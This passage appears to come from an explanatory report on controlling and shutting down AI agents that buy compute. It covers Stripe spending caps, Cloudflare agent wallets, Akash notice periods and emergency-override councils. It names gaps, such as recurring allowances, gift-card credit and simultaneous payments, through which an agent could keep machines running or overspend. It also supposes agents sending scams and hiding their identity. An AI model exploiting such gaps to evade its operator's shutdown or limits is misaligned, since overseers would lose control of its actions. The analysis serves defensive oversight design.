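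The operator can also cap what an agent spends. Stripe Projects, which lets coding agents set up and pay for services from many companies, limits spending to $100 a month per provider by default. According to Cloudflare (2026), which helped design the system, Stripe sends the seller a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number.

An agent can stay within its limit at each provider and still spend a lot in total. Banna counts 49 providers in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. An agent that spent $100 a month at each would spend $4,900 a month, although many of the providers don't sell machines. Customers can now set a different limit for each provider and see all their costs in one place. A careful operator could set most limits close to zero and raise them when the agent needs something.

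Spending caps limit only future purchases. If an agent with a $100 cap spends the full amount on a month of server time, lowering the cap to zero the next day won't turn the server off.

For that, the operator needs an agreement with the seller about who can order a stop. It should name at least two people, in case one is asleep or has left the company, and say how the seller will verify a request, such as by calling a number agreed in advance. It should also set a deadline for the seller to turn the machine off and confirm this. A one-hour deadline gives the operator a much better estimate of d than a promise to act "as soon as support reads the ticket".

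### Cloudflare's agent wallets

Cloudflare plans to put several of these controls into one product. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes two types of wallet. A person owns the Account Wallet and can deposit and withdraw money. Each agent gets a Virtual Wallet, which it uses through an API key to pay for online services with stablecoins. The owner can set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment size.

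Cloudflare announced the wallets in August 2026, before most of this worked. Customers could reserve a username, but Cloudflare warned in its documentation that they couldn't yet send, receive or hold money. In the announcement, Papper also didn't name the company that will hold customers' funds. This matters for cancellation because that company may be able to freeze the funds even if the owner can't.

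Papper argues that spending limits give agents more freedom. An owner will worry less about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000, and $10 is enough to try many services that cost a few cents each. If an agent needs more, a person can raise its limit or approve a single extra payment. This is sensible for buying data. If the agent bought computing power, the cap would also keep the remaining runtime short, since $10 would pay for ten hours of a $1-an-hour machine.

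A recurring allowance can keep compute running indefinitely. Papper gives the example of a company that allows each employee $100 a week for AI services. If an agent had the same allowance and Akash accepted payment from its wallet, it could run the machine in the earlier example for about $86 a week indefinitely without breaking a rule. In the formula, the allowance counts as income. The operator has to set it to zero as part of the shutdown, because the agent might never reach its limit.

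The list of approved merchants may be the most useful control for someone worried about an agent renting machines. An agent that needs weather data and maps has no reason to pay a GPU marketplace, so its owner can leave those off. The list shouldn't include shops that sell gift cards or other transferable credit either, because the wallet's rules no longer apply once the agent has exchanged its money for credit.

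The controls are also fairly simple. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that each one checks a single payment against a fixed limit. An owner can't use them to require approval before the agent's first purchase from a new merchant, or to stop it from paying two merchants for the same thing within an hour. The owner has to build rules like these into the software that runs the agent.

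Payments made at the same moment might also exceed the allowance. Suppose an agent has $10 left and sends five payments of $4 together. If the system checks all five before deducting any, they all pass and the agent spends $20. A wallet can prevent this by setting aside the money as soon as it approves a payment. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare hasn't published how its allowance handles this case. An owner could test it with a few small payments before putting a large balance in the wallet.

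All of these guardrails are optional, according to Fortune (2026). A careless owner could therefore give an agent a wallet with no limits.

The usernames might help a seller find the person behind an agent. In Papper's example, a research agent could identify itself as research.example.cloudflare.pay, and a seller that saw it attacking somebody would know which organisation to contact. However, agents can choose not to identify themselves. Soon after the launch, a commenter quoted by InfoQ also found that someone else had already taken their company's name and several variants of it, so a hosting company shouldn't stop a machine just because the request comes from the right username.

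### What honest customers lose

If somebody can stop a machine within an hour, an honest customer can lose it that quickly too. Akash introduced its notice periods because hosts had no way to warn tenants before closing a lease. A host that needed to replace hardware had to either cut off its tenants without warning or put off the work. Tenants couldn't tell a considerate host from one that would drop them overnight.

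AWS makes a similar choice for its largest machines, called UltraServers. If it detects a fault in a reserved UltraServer, it tells the customer but generally leaves the work running to avoid disrupting it. Many customers would rather finish a job on a faulty machine than lose it halfway through.

This conflict is smaller than it appears because Akash's notice period restricts the host, while the tenant can close the lease at any time. An operator who holds the wallet key can therefore have 30 days' protection against the host and still shut down its own agent within minutes. The notice period delays a shutdown only when the tenant is causing harm or the operator has lost the key.

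Customers can also reduce how much notice they need. If a three-week model training run saves its progress every hour, the customer loses at most an hour of work in a sudden stop, plus the time it takes to find another machine. A database that customers write to every second needs more warning. Bids on Akash can come with different notice periods, such as 72 hours or one hour, so tenants can choose one that suits their work.

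Token holders approved the notice rule in June 2026 as part of a larger upgrade. Polkachu's *Prop 328* shows that the same vote covered a redesign of the system's price data and a fix for a marketplace bug. Voters could not approve the fix without the notice rule, or choose a version of the rule with an emergency exception.

### An emergency exception

An exception would let a host keep its promise to ordinary tenants and still cut off an attacker immediately. Cloud contracts already contain such clauses, and Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* quotes an older one from Google. Under that clause, Google may automatically suspend a customer who breaks the usage rules in a way that could disrupt its services, its network or other customers, or allow unauthorised access. The suspension may go only as far and last only as long as necessary.

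That clause mostly protects Google and its customers. An agent that writes scam messages might not disrupt anything on Google's network, so Google would have to rely on its other powers to suspend it. A clause for GPU marketplaces should also cover serious harm to people outside the marketplace.

Somebody then has to decide whether an emergency exists, though in a few cases a program can do this. L2BEAT, which assesses networks built on top of Ethereum, expects them to give users at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change. It makes an exception for bugs that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Akash's chain can't detect a botnet this way, because it records a lease's price and owner but not what the workload is doing.

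People would have to decide, and smaller groups are faster. *Legitimate Overrides*, which examines how blockchain projects respond to emergencies, reports these median times to contain one:

| Who decides | Median time |
|---|---|
| A small group chosen by the project's team | About 30 minutes |
| An elected or appointed council | About 90 minutes |
| A vote of token holders | Days |

Most of those cases probably involved stolen money, which anyone can watch moving on a public blockchain. A panel judging a complaint about a rented GPU would have less evidence and might take longer. Even so, a council that took a day would reduce d from 30 days to one.

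The host would be faster still, since it could act without asking anyone, but it might lie. Suppose a tenant pays $144 a day and somebody else offers $200 for the same machine. A host with a 30-day notice period could earn an extra $1,680 over those 30 days by inventing an emergency. If a panel later caught half of all false claims, the penalty would have to be more than $3,360 to make lying unprofitable.

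One workable compromise would let the host pause the workload immediately, as long as it published a reason and put down a deposit. A council would then have 24 hours to review the evidence. If it agreed with the host, the lease would end. If it didn't, the host would have to restart the workload and compensate the tenant. The host should lose its deposit only for a dishonest claim, because otherwise even a careful host might hesitate to stop a real attack.

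The host should keep the tenant's data during the pause. Vast.ai already lets customers copy their data from a stopped machine. If Akash had the same rule, a pause would interrupt an innocent tenant's service for a day without erasing a month of their work.

L2BEAT's *Stages update* calls for at least 75% of a security council to agree before it can override a network's normal rules. On a council of eight, that means six members, so it couldn't act if three were unavailable. That is a reasonable standard for ending a lease against the tenant's will. Two or three members should be enough to extend a pause for another day while the council gathers evidence, because the tenant loses much less if they are wrong.
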